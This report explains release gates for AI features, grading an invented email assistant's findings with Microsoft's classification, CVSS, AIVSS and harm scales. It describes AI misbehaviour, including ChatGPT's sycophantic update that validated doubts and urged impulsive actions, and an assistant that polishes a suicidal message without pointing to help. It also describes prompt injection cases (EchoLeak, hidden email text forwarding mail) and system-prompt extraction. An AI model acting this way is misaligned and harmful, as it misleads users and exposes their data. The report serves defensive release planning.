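# Release gates for AI features: grading safety findings, deciding what blocks a private beta or a public launch, and outside sign-off

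## What a release gate is and why AI features need their own

A release gate is a decision point at which a software team must show that a feature is safe enough for the next, larger group of users. Teams have long used gates for ordinary software and now also use them for AI features, which are parts of a product that rely on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to summarise documents, answer questions or carry out tasks. At the gate, somebody compares the test results with rules the team set beforehand, and the feature goes forward, waits or goes back.

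Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, described a release gate at a company building a marketing assistant for its own staff. Each new version went through a set of test conversations, and a program used the scores to decide whether to promote it, hold it or roll it back. A version went forward only if it met all five thresholds, including a pass rate of at least 95% on safety tests. Any score below 70% of its threshold triggered an immediate rollback, while engineers judged narrower misses. Over 38 test runs, the gate caught two versions bad enough to roll back. But a pass rate alone makes a poor gate, because a version could fail one safety test in twenty and still go forward, whatever that test was about.

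Teams therefore record each safety or security failure of the feature as a separate finding, with the evidence that shows it. A finding's severity is how bad the consequences could be, which teams usually express as a grade. A release's exposure is how many people use the feature, how often, and with what powers. A blocking criterion is a rule, set before testing, about which findings or failure rates stop a release. A sign-off is a named party's recorded statement that the feature meets a stated condition for release. It covers only that condition, so a security lead who signs off on the attack tests has not vouched for the quality of the summaries.

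### The usual stages

Most releases widen in steps, from the company's own staff to a private beta and then to a public launch. A private beta is a release to a limited, invited group under conditions the team can control. A public launch opens the feature to everyone the product serves. Companies name these steps differently. Google's *What are software testing phases and GA?* uses "alpha" for a limited test, typically by invitation, and "beta" for broader customer testing that Google often announces publicly, so an invitation-only beta is closer to Google's alpha. The software industry usually calls a public launch "general availability", or GA, which for Google means that the feature is open to all customers and ready for them to rely on in their daily work.

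Staff use, which software companies call dogfooding, adds real tasks to the artificial ones in a test suite. The users are few, they know the product is unfinished, and the company can withdraw it without a public announcement. Staff use can still reveal serious failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks produced failures that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Its later account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with its own testing and close monitoring.

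Claude in Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic, went through all three stages in public view. The extension lets Anthropic's model Claude read web pages, click and type for the user. Anthropic's staff used early versions to manage calendars, draft email replies and file expense reports. The company opened a pilot in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company admitted 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list, looked for people whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and blocked Claude from whole categories of website, including financial services.

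The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic ran 123 test cases and measured the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attacks that make the feature do what the attacker wants. It was 23.6% without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic admitted 1,000 people to the pilot with the rate at 11.2%, and said it wanted to bring such figures much closer to zero before releasing the extension more widely. It went ahead with the pilot because internal tests could not reproduce how people really browse, or how malicious content reaches them.

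General release followed in late August 2026, judging by the date of GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the release opened the extension to every paid plan and also made it the default for Claude to act without asking the user to approve each action. A separate program checks each action against the user's request. In the pilot, acting without approval had been an experimental option. A team that treats a public launch only as an increase in users will miss changes like this, which raise exposure even for people who already had the feature.

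A public launch also makes a feature a more attractive target, because attackers gain little from one that only a few hundred or a thousand people have. A private beta doesn't have to be secret, and Anthropic announced its own.

### An invented example: the email assistant

An invented case makes the later choices easier to follow. A company adds an assistant to its email product. The assistant can summarise, draft, send and delete mail, and it runs on a language model that the company rents from a supplier. The company plans a private beta of 500 invited adults for six weeks, and then a public launch to 2 million users. Before the beta, its testers record six findings:

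- **F1.** Hidden text in an incoming message makes the assistant forward private mail, with no click from the user. This happened in 3 of 200 attacks.
- **F2.** The assistant deletes the wrong thread in 1 of 400 requests to tidy up the inbox. The user can recover the thread for 30 days.
- **F3.** The assistant helps to polish a message that expresses suicidal intent, without pointing the writer to help, in 2 of 50 tests.
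- **F4.** The assistant reverses the meaning of a sentence in 1 of 150 summaries.
- **F5.** Summaries contain errors in 6% of Spanish mail, against 2% of English mail.
- **F6.** The assistant reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's text.

Suppose each user of this invented product asks for one tidy-up a week. The beta then produces 3,000 requests in six weeks, and F2 deletes seven or eight threads that somebody wanted. At the same rate, the public launch produces 5,000 wrong deletions every week. F1's rate is per attack, so the number of leaks depends on how many attackers target the product rather than how many people use it, and the team will learn almost nothing about the number of attackers from the beta.

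### How AI findings differ from ordinary bugs

Release gates for ordinary software are based mainly on the severity of flaws. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* advises teams to set a "bug bar" early and never relax it. The bar might require engineers to fix every known vulnerability rated critical or important within a set time. Exceptions need approval from a manager senior enough for the risk, and they expire. This advice suits flaws that an engineer can reproduce at will and then remove, but engineers often can't do either with problems found in a language model.

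Test results for AI features are hard to reproduce because the model's output involves chance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a test may pass in one run and fail in the next even though nobody has changed the system. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

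In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve setups of model, software and settings ten times each on 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same setup. Half of the setups used "temperature 0", which should remove chance by making the model always choose the most likely next word. Their results still varied, partly because computers carry out and group the underlying arithmetic slightly differently from run to run. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these early differences led to different approaches to the problem.

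One of their setups solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. The all-five figure is more relevant to a safety gate, because a person who uses an assistant every day needs it to behave every time. So an engineer who repeats the tidy-up request from F2 and sees the right thread disappear has learned very little. "Could not reproduce" is a good reason to close an ordinary bug report, but not this one. The finding has to be recorded as a count, 1 in 400, instead of a yes or no.

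Flaws in AI features can also be hard to remove, and prompt injection is the clearest case. Security engineers often compare it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is misleading. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by properly using a database's ability to keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation because it receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection. Training and filters make it less frequent, and the risk left after such fixes and safeguards is called residual risk.

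Anthropic's later results are better than that argument might suggest, though they do not refute it. By the time of the public launch, no attack in the original test succeeded against the company's newest models, so Anthropic retired the test as too easy and moved to stronger attacks from professional testers. Without extra safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded. With the safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. In its safety advice to users, Anthropic reported a rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a different internal test, and still warned that the chance of an attack was "non-zero". Because the tests changed, the figures do not show a continuous decline, and a zero means only that no attack in that particular test worked.

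The team therefore cannot count on a complete fix for F1, but it can reduce how often attacks succeed or limit what a successful attack achieves. David C favours limiting what an attack achieves, and passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the invented assistant could summarise a stranger's message but could not forward other mail while doing so. He adds that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

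Some AI findings involve no breach. In F3 nobody steals data or exceeds their permissions, and the assistant does what the user asked. The harm comes from what the assistant says, so a gate designed to catch intruders can miss it. In April 2025, OpenAI's review missed this kind of harm in an update that made the model behind ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company's blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Other automated tests gave good results, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked the new version. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that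 the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began a full rollback three days later. It then committed to treating behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds to block a launch, even when it had only indirect measures or testers' impressions. The episode also counts against user approval as evidence of safety. OpenAI believes that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem, since people sometimes reward agreement. Because user approval can encourage this fault, the trial users' approval was a weak check for it.

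The last difference is that a product built on a rented model can change after the gate has approved it, even if its own code stays the same. Ordinary software changes when its developers change it or adopt a new version of a component. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Customers of one, the Chinese company DeepSeek, put the name "deepseek-chat" in their code to select a model. That name stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. All nine companies offer dated or numbered versions, and requesting one is a sensible precaution, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they receive is the one in the published safety tests. The supplier's filters and hidden instructions can change too.

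Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report a possible case of such a change in *Test Before You Deploy*. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a security check the next. They suspected that the supplier had silently changed something on its side, but acknowledged that a customer often cannot tell such a change from ordinary randomness. A customer can separate the two only by running the tests repeatedly before and after a suspected change. The paper's trial, with 25 prompts run three to five times each, was too small to do this reliably.

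A team also can't stay on an old version indefinitely, because suppliers retire models, often within twelve to eighteen months of general release according to *AI Assurance* (2026), which recommends treating every move to a new model as a release. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, sets a higher threshold, calling for renewed review when an update significantly expands what a model can do. That threshold is reasonable for the supplier but too high for the email company, because an update that added no new ability but doubled the rate of F2 would mean 10,000 lost threads a week instead of 5,000.

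## How to grade the severity of a finding

A severity grade lets a team compare findings that have little in common. The email assistant's six findings include a leak, a deletion, an unsafe reply and two kinds of faulty summary, and no single measurement covers them all. Security teams have graded software flaws for decades, and most published schemes for grading AI findings grew out of that practice. They work fairly well for F1, the leak, but give little guidance on F3, the message about suicide.

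### Microsoft's classification for AI systems

Microsoft's security staff use a published classification to grade reported flaws in its AI products as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. For prompt injection, the grade depends on what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do. An attack that takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if the victim does nothing and Important if the victim must click at least once. Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is to carry out. F1 sends out private mail with no click, so it is Critical.

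Some attacks infer hidden data from a model's answers. Their severity depends on whether Microsoft's scheme for online services classes the data as Highly Confidential, Confidential, General or Public. If an attacker can reconstruct training records, the flaw is Important for either confidential class, Moderate for General data and Low for Public data. If an attacker can learn only whether a record was in the training data, the flaw is Moderate for the confidential classes and Low for the rest.

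Microsoft defines the two confidential classes by the harm that disclosure would do to the business and its shareholders, partners or customers. This leads to some odd rankings, such as rating the copying of a confidential model Critical but the extraction of another user's confidential input to that model only Important. A company may reasonably rank its own losses this way, but an email provider that borrowed the table would rank its users' privacy below its supplier's trade secrets.

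Microsoft no longer counts extraction of the system prompt as a vulnerability, so F6 gets no severity grade under its scheme. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the scheme in 2023, listed prompt extraction and graded it by how confidential the prompt was. The newer rule works only if developers keep passwords and other secrets out of the prompt.

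Microsoft does not grade the severity of content problems. It lists categories such as self-harm, hate speech, election integrity and fairness, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, based on the depth of the model's response, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. F3 might not be in scope, because the self-harm category covers content that promotes, glorifies or encourages self-harm, and in F3 the assistant only improved the wording of a message. A team that adopted this classification unchanged would grade the leak but not F3, which could end in a death.

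### The bug bar behind the classification

The AI classification extends Microsoft's older "bug bar", a table that sets the severity of each kind of bug in advance. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* grades an attack that makes a server unusable by whether the attacker has to log in, whether the outage is permanent, and whether the feature is common, meaning that it is on by default or reaches more than 10% of users. A bug that lets an anonymous attacker permanently disable a common feature is Important. If the attacker has to log in and the outage is brief, the bug is Low. An engineer can look up the grade in a minute, and nobody can lower it because a launch is close. However, the table covers only the kinds of failure its writers foresaw.

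The AI classification changed some of the bug bar's grades, so "Important" does not mean the same thing in both. In the bug bar, running an attacker's code on someone's computer drops from Critical to Important only if the victim takes "extensive" action, such as typing in a web address. Clicking a link in an email does not count. In the AI classification, one click is enough to lower the grade. On the other hand, the bug bar rates the disclosure of personal information as Important, while the AI classification rates the theft of another user's data without a click as Critical.

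A supplement on machine learning by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) came between the two. It covered only deliberate attacks and described nine threats, such as poisoned training data and stolen models, without grading them. The 2023 classification added grades and kept the focus on attackers, but excluded cases in which only the attacker sees the manipulated response. This makes sense for security, because people who trick a chatbot into insulting them have harmed nobody else, but it fails for F3, where the person who types the request is also the person in danger.

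### CVSS and AIVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, gives a security flaw a score from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes how version 3.1 works. An assessor chooses values for eight metrics. Four describe where the attack can come from, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to take part. A fifth, Scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The last three record the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability. A formula turns these values into a base score, which is Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

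EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely resembles F1. An attacker could send an email that nobody needed to open, and the assistant would read it while answering a routine question and leak data. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (Critical), according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and Spain's national cybersecurity institute lists the same score in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (High), as Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows.

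The two assessments differ on two of the eight metrics. The database's assessors judged that the damage stayed within the vulnerable component and that integrity was unaffected, while Microsoft judged that the damage reached beyond that component and caused a low loss of integrity. With Scope unchanged, the formula adds an exploitability score (here 3.9) to an impact score (3.6) and gives 7.5. With Scope changed, it weights the impact differently and multiplies the total by 1.08, which raises the score to 8.6. Adding the low loss of integrity brings it to 9.3. The rating can also depend on the scale used. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists another Copilot leak as High by CVSS, at 7.5, but Critical on Microsoft's own scale.

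CVSS has no metric for most harmful content. F3 takes no data, corrupts no files and interrupts no service, so all three impact metrics are "none" and the base score is zero. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) argues for keeping CVSS for attacks on AI systems and grading harmful output by its outcome: the type of harm, the audience, the real-world exposure and the customer's worst case. In Barlow's example, hateful language does far more damage in marketing for a children's book than on an internal company page, though the technical facts are identical. Barlow's employer, Intigriti, sells custom severity tables and so gains from this conclusion, but F3's zero score supports it. CVSS 4.0 has a "Safety" metric, but Barlow points out that it covers injuries that result from exploiting a technical flaw.

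OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has built a scoring system for AI agents on top of CVSS. Version 0.8 of AIVSS came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, in a joint publication with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. OWASP starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds an uplift for the agent's powers:

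Uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1.00 for flaws that attackers already exploit, 0.97 for those with a working demonstration and 0.50 for theoretical ones. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones.

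Suppose the email company scores F1 this way. A network attack that needs no privileges or user action, and causes a high loss of confidentiality but no other impact, has a CVSS 4.0 base score of 8.7. The assistant forwards mail without asking and acts on plain language, so autonomy and language score 1 each. Tools, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory score 0.5 each, and the other three factors score 0, for a sum of 4.5. The testers have a working attack, so the last multiplier is 0.97. The uplift is 1.3 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 0.57, and adding it to the base score gives 9.3 before mitigation.

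| Method | Judgement that decides the result | Grade for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI classification | No click needed | Critical |
| CVSS 3.1 | Scope unchanged, integrity intact | 7.5, High |
| CVSS 3.1 | Scope changed, low loss of integrity | 9.3, Critical |
| AIVSS 0.8 | Weak or no mitigation | 9.3, Critical |
| AIVSS 0.8 | Partial mitigation | 7.7, High |
| AIVSS 0.8 | Strong mitigation | 6.2, Medium |

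For F1, the choice of mitigation factor alone moves the AIVSS grade from Critical to Medium. If the assessor judges the safeguards to be strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67, a factor OWASP describes as provisional. This lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no finding behind strong safeguards can be High or Critical, whatever its consequences. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can show otherwise, and the team should follow that default for F1. The testers measured 3 successes in 200 attacks with the existing safeguards on. If the team takes that low success rate into account, also discounting the score for those safeguards would count them twice.

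AIVSS also raises scores. All ten of OWASP's worked examples are rated High or Critical in the end. In one of them, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate results, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. With that example's factor sum of 6.5 and the default multipliers, any flaw with a base score of 1.8 or more is rated High. With the factor scores from F1, F3 would get a 4.4 even if its base score were zero, and so would a harmless quirk of the assistant.

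This makes AIVSS a weak tool for ranking findings within one product. It is better at showing when the agent's powers are the main problem, and OWASP sensibly recommends cutting autonomy or tool access then, before patching the flaw. OWASP also warns users not to average the scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 9 to 10. But its own formula subtracts and multiplies those scores, which also assumes equal steps, so a team should rely on the severity band more than the exact score.

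### Scales that grade the harm itself

Alternatively, severity can be graded by the harm to people. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts to rate AI risks on a five-level scale, from Negligible to Catastrophic, for each of ten types of harm. A financial loss below $10,000 is Negligible, and one between $1 million and $100 million is Substantial. A privacy breach involving identifiable data is Minor if it affects up to 1,000 people and Substantial if it affects up to a million. Injuries without loss of life are at most Minor, and between 1 and 99 casualties is Substantial. When a risk involves several types of harm, the highest level counts.

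Unlike CVSS and Microsoft's classification, the scale has a grade for F3. However, it was built for risks to whole societies, and most of a product team's findings would fall into its bottom two levels. A broken leg or a leak of one person's medical correspondence is Minor at most. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a version with three more types of harm: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The AI Incident Database, describing the ten-type version, does not assert that a given level is equivalent across types of harm. A "Substantial" privacy breach need not be as bad as a "Substantial" number of casualties, so a team that applies one release rule to both is making its own judgment that they are equally severe.

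Medicine has a scale better suited to single incidents. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used the World Health Organization's classes of patient harm (none, mild, moderate, severe and death) to grade wrong advice that an AI model might repeat, and wrote a short reason for each grade. The written reasons are worth adopting because they let later readers check the grades.

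The invented email company needs a scale that covers leaks and harmful text alike. It uses four severity classes:

- **S1:** severe harm that cannot be undone
- **S2:** serious harm that can be undone at a cost
- **S3:** limited harm that the user can notice and correct
- **S4:** negligible harm

The team starts grading a finding by identifying the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Grading by the average outcome would understate the severity of a leak, since leaks often give a stranger only unimportant information. Harms that require a chain of unlikely events don't count. Almost any wrong sentence could somehow contribute to a death, so counting such cases would put nearly every finding in S1.

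The team next asks whether the harm can be reversed and whether anyone will notice in time to reverse it. If a deleted thread can be restored for 30 days, a user has to notice it is gone within that time to recover it. The team also asks who bears the harm. A person who switches on the assistant has accepted some risk, but F1 exposes letters from friends, patients or clients who never agreed to it. A finding should also get a higher grade if it affects children, people in crisis or others who are less able to protect themselves.

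For the number affected, the team counts the people harmed by one occurrence, not the total across all users, because that total depends on the size of the release. The last factor is ease of triggering, meaning what has to happen before the harm occurs. Microsoft's distinction between attacks that need no click and those that need one is a rough measure of this. The team uses ease of triggering only to choose between two neighbouring classes, so that a severe harm never falls to S3 just because the attack takes some skill.

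### Whether likelihood belongs in the grade

Ease of triggering is close to likelihood, and some schemes include likelihood itself. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers for advanced AI systems by expected harm, which combines the size of a harm with its probability. The practical case for this is strong because a team has limited time, and a leak that occurs in 150 of 200 attacks deserves attention before one that occurs in 3 of 200. A grade that leaves out probability also encourages people to win arguments by imagining a worse outcome.

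But a combined grade hides information the team needs to decide on a release. Suppose a team rates harm and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A rare disaster (5 × 1) and a constant nuisance (1 × 5) both score 5, although the team might tolerate the nuisance in a beta but block any release over the disaster. Likelihood also changes with each release. F2 will delete far more threads after the launch than during the beta, but each loss is equally bad for the person affected. Attacks also become more likely once the product is worth attacking.

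Combining severity and likelihood in one grade also lets people who want to ship a feature lower the grade of a severe finding by arguing that the failure is rare, which is easier than arguing that a death is minor. Wunder and colleagues note that FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, says its scores measure severity and should not be used to measure risk. In their survey, 56% of users nevertheless used CVSS in their risk assessments.

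It is better to record severity and the measured rate separately and combine them only in the blocking criterion. Aviation similarly classes a failure by its effects before setting how rare it has to be. The separation is never complete, since "worst plausible harm" already excludes some outcomes as too unlikely. But it keeps the test counts out of the grade and limits the judgement about probability to the word "plausible", which the team can debate openly.

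### The grades of F1 to F6

| Finding | Worst plausible harm | Can it be undone? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: forwards private mail | Exposure of medical, legal or financial secrets | No | S1 |
| F2: deletes the wrong thread | Loss of important records | Yes, for 30 days | S2 |
| F3: polishes a message expressing suicidal intent | A death that help might have prevented | No | S1 |
| F4: reverses the meaning of a sentence | A wrong decision about money or work | Usually, at a cost | S2 |
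| F5: more errors in Spanish summaries | Repeated small mistakes, mostly for one group | Yes | S3 |
| F6: reveals the system prompt | Slight help to an attacker | No | S4 |

F1 is S1 because nobody can recall mail that a stranger has read. F3 is S1 because the worst plausible harm is a death, and the person at risk is in no position to catch the assistant's mistake. It keeps that grade even though the assistant did not create the danger and nobody can say how often pointing the user to help would change the outcome. F2 would be S3 if every user noticed the missing thread, and S1 if the company deleted mail immediately and permanently. F6 stays at S4 as long as the prompt contains no secrets. A password in the prompt would be a separate finding with its own grade.

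F4's grade is open to dispute, but S2 is the better grade for the product as it stands. People read summaries to avoid opening the original, and a user who reads "the landlord accepts" when the landlord has refused sees nothing that looks wrong. The harm therefore fails S3's condition that the user can notice it. The argument for S3 is that most reversed sentences are about trivial things and the original message is one click away. If the designers showed the source sentence beside each claim in the summary, F4 could drop to S3 even if the model didn't improve.

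The grade for F5 depends on whether unequal treatment is a harm in itself or only a count of smaller harms. Each error is limited and usually correctable, which supports S3. But Spanish-speaking users get three times as many errors, and none of them can see the difference by looking at their own mail. Microsoft's fairness category covers reduced quality of service for particular groups but gives no grade. The MIT scale rates "noticeable bias" as Negligible and "clear" discrimination as Minor, so the grade depends on which description the assessor chooses.

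S3 is defensible here if the team records the gap between the languages as part of the finding and measures F4 separately in Spanish. If the extra Spanish errors include many reversed meanings, they belong under F4 at S2. F5 would need a higher grade from the start in a product that summarised medical or immigration letters, because the same small errors would do more damage.

### How far raters agree

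Disagreements like these are normal even among specialists using an established scale. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who used CVSS in their work to assess four flaws each, from a set of eight, with version 3.1. On Scope, the metric that helped separate the two EchoLeak scores, about 60% chose one value and 40% the other for every flaw the researchers examined. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope would give "10 coin tosses". Another admitted to choosing a value arbitrarily to force a low score.

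Nine months later, 59 of the participants assessed two of their earlier flaws again, and 68% of them, a widely quoted figure, changed at least one severity grade. Of the 118 repeated assessments, 51 (43%) changed, which is still poor for a scale with five possible grades. The researchers had picked flaws and metrics that experts found troublesome, so grades may be more consistent in ordinary cases. CVSS 4.0 has since replaced the Scope metric with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for the systems connected to it.

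In one survey, years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often participants chose the values that the official guidance supports. Those who consulted the guidance while scoring chose these values more often, but about 30% of participants had never read it. The survey can't prove that reading the guidance caused the difference, but keeping worked examples next to the scale takes little effort and may help.

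Studies of harmful AI output find a similar pattern. They usually report agreement as alpha or kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, four raters reached an alpha of 0.63 on whether a prompt was harmful but only 0.43 to 0.56 on aspects of its severity. They ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99) but disagreed on how severe each one was. They also gave their highest ratings to harms close to their own experience of disability. The email company should therefore have Spanish speakers grade F5 and people who know suicide prevention grade F3.

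When raters differ, they tend to differ by one step. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports this for a four-point scale, even though its dataset concentrated on borderline cases. After the researchers reduced the scale to harmful or safe, kappa was 0.55. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and extreme mismatches were almost absent. Agreement can also be high. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 raters reached an alpha of 0.80 on a five-point scale, but they disagreed noticeably at the severe end for one of the models.

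The team should spend its effort at the boundary between S1 and S2, where a difference of one step may decide whether the feature ships. A one-step difference between S3 and S4 hardly matters. Two people should grade each finding separately, give reasons, and compare only afterwards. If they disagree, a third opinion is worth the extra time, because always taking the more severe grade overstates the harm. In *DisaBench*, raters disagreed about 143 of the models' responses, and a fifth rater judged 57 of those harmful and 86 safe.

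AI models can also grade findings, and they are often more consistent than people. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave three models the same detailed written definitions and asked them to judge the user's intent in test conversations. For non-violent crime, the models were not unanimous on 84 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 301 for three human raters. But consistent graders can share a bias. *StereoTales* (2026) found that 23 models agreed with one another more than people did when rating harmful stereotypes, but gave the top rating less readily than people, a bias that would do the most damage at S1.

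A model's agreement with experts can also be weaker than it looks. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model's judgements of counselling dialogues matched those of human experts in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The comparison also tested only whether a response was harmful, which is easier than grading how harmful it was. But MIT reports that the AI system behind its incident tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. A model is useful as an extra grader that flags findings the humans may have rated too low, but a person should decide what counts as S1.

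### Capability thresholds measure something else

"High" and "Critical" also appear, with a different meaning, in the safety policies of companies that build the largest models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) uses them to rate what a model can do. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

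These thresholds concern much larger harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and says that it handles many lesser harms by other means. F3 is S1 for the email company because one person might die, which is far below OpenAI's definition of severe. The thresholds also measure a model's capabilities rather than its faults, so a model that works as intended can cross the High threshold. A model far below every threshold can still forward private mail to a stranger.

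The email company therefore cannot use its supplier's capability rating to grade its own findings, or treat a low rating as evidence that the assistant is safe. The rating is relevant to a finding only when a tester gets past the safeguards around a dangerous capability. If the email assistant gave a tester real help with a biological weapon, the company would have an S1 finding and an urgent reason to call its supplier.

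## What blocks a private beta and what blocks a public launch

A severity grade doesn't affect a release until a rule attaches a consequence to it. The email company writes its blocking criteria before testing begins, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. No standard prescribes the example criteria in the table below, and a company with a more dangerous product would want stricter ones.

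| Severity class | Private beta | Public launch |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Blocks | Blocks |
| S2 | Blocks, unless a beta condition contains the harm | Blocks |
| S3 | Does not block | Blocks above a rate fixed in advance |
| S4 | Does not block | Does not block |

A beta condition restricts who takes part in the beta or what the feature can do there. The condition contains a harm if the harm affects only people who agreed to the risk and the team can remedy it.

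In this report, an S1 or S2 finding blocks a release until the team has changed the feature and the failure no longer appears in a new round of tests large enough to detect it. The team doesn't have to prove that the failure will never happen, because nobody can prove that about prompt injection. An S3 finding needs no fix if its rate is below the limit.

Applied to the six findings, the rules give these results:

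| Finding | Private beta | Public launch |
|---|---|---|
| F1: forwards private mail (S1) | Blocked until the assistant loses the power to send | Blocked until attacks fail with every launch power switched on |
| F2: deletes the wrong thread (S2) | Allowed, with longer recovery and a weekly list of deletions | Blocked |
| F3: polishes a message expressing suicidal intent (S1) | Blocked | Blocked |
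| F4: reverses the meaning of a sentence (S2) | Blocked until summaries show their sources | Blocked above the fixed rate, once F4 has dropped to S3 |
| F5: more errors in Spanish (S3) | Allowed | Blocked for Spanish |
| F6: reveals the system prompt (S4) | Allowed | Allowed |

The company can clear F1 for the beta quickly by letting the assistant write drafts that only the user can send. Hidden text then cannot make the assistant forward anything. The testers still have to look for other ways data could leak, since EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that resembles F1, leaked data while Copilot answered a routine question. At launch the company can keep sending disabled, or restore it and run the attacks again.

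The 30-day period in which users can recover a thread doesn't make F2 safe enough for the beta, which lasts 42 days. A thread that disappears in the first week would become unrecoverable before the beta ends. The company therefore keeps everything the assistant deletes until 30 days after the beta ends, and sends each user a weekly list of deletions so that they notice missing threads.

With F4, the user acts on the false summary outside the product, perhaps by signing a lease, so an undo button would not help. The company instead shows the source sentence beside each claim, which lowers F4 to S3.

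For F5, suppose the team has set a limit of 3% faulty summaries in each language. English passes at 2% and Spanish fails at 6%. If the limit applied to all mail combined and a tenth of it were in Spanish, the overall rate would be 2.4% and the feature would pass. The company could launch in English first, which prevents the faulty Spanish summaries but leaves Spanish speakers without the feature. In the meantime, it should invite enough Spanish speakers to the beta to measure progress.

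### Expected harm at the two stages

The two stages have different criteria mainly because of a short calculation:

Expected harm = users × uses per user × failure rate

The result is a number of failures. The severity classes are not numbers, so the company compares these counts only within one class.

The first estimate for F2 assumed one tidy-up request per user per week. Suppose instead that people like the feature and ask five times a week, or 30 times in six weeks. At F2's rate of 1 in 400, that gives:

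- **Private beta:** 500 × 30 ÷ 400 = 37.5, or about 38 wrong deletions
- **Public launch:** 2,000,000 × 30 ÷ 400 = 150,000 wrong deletions in the first six weeks

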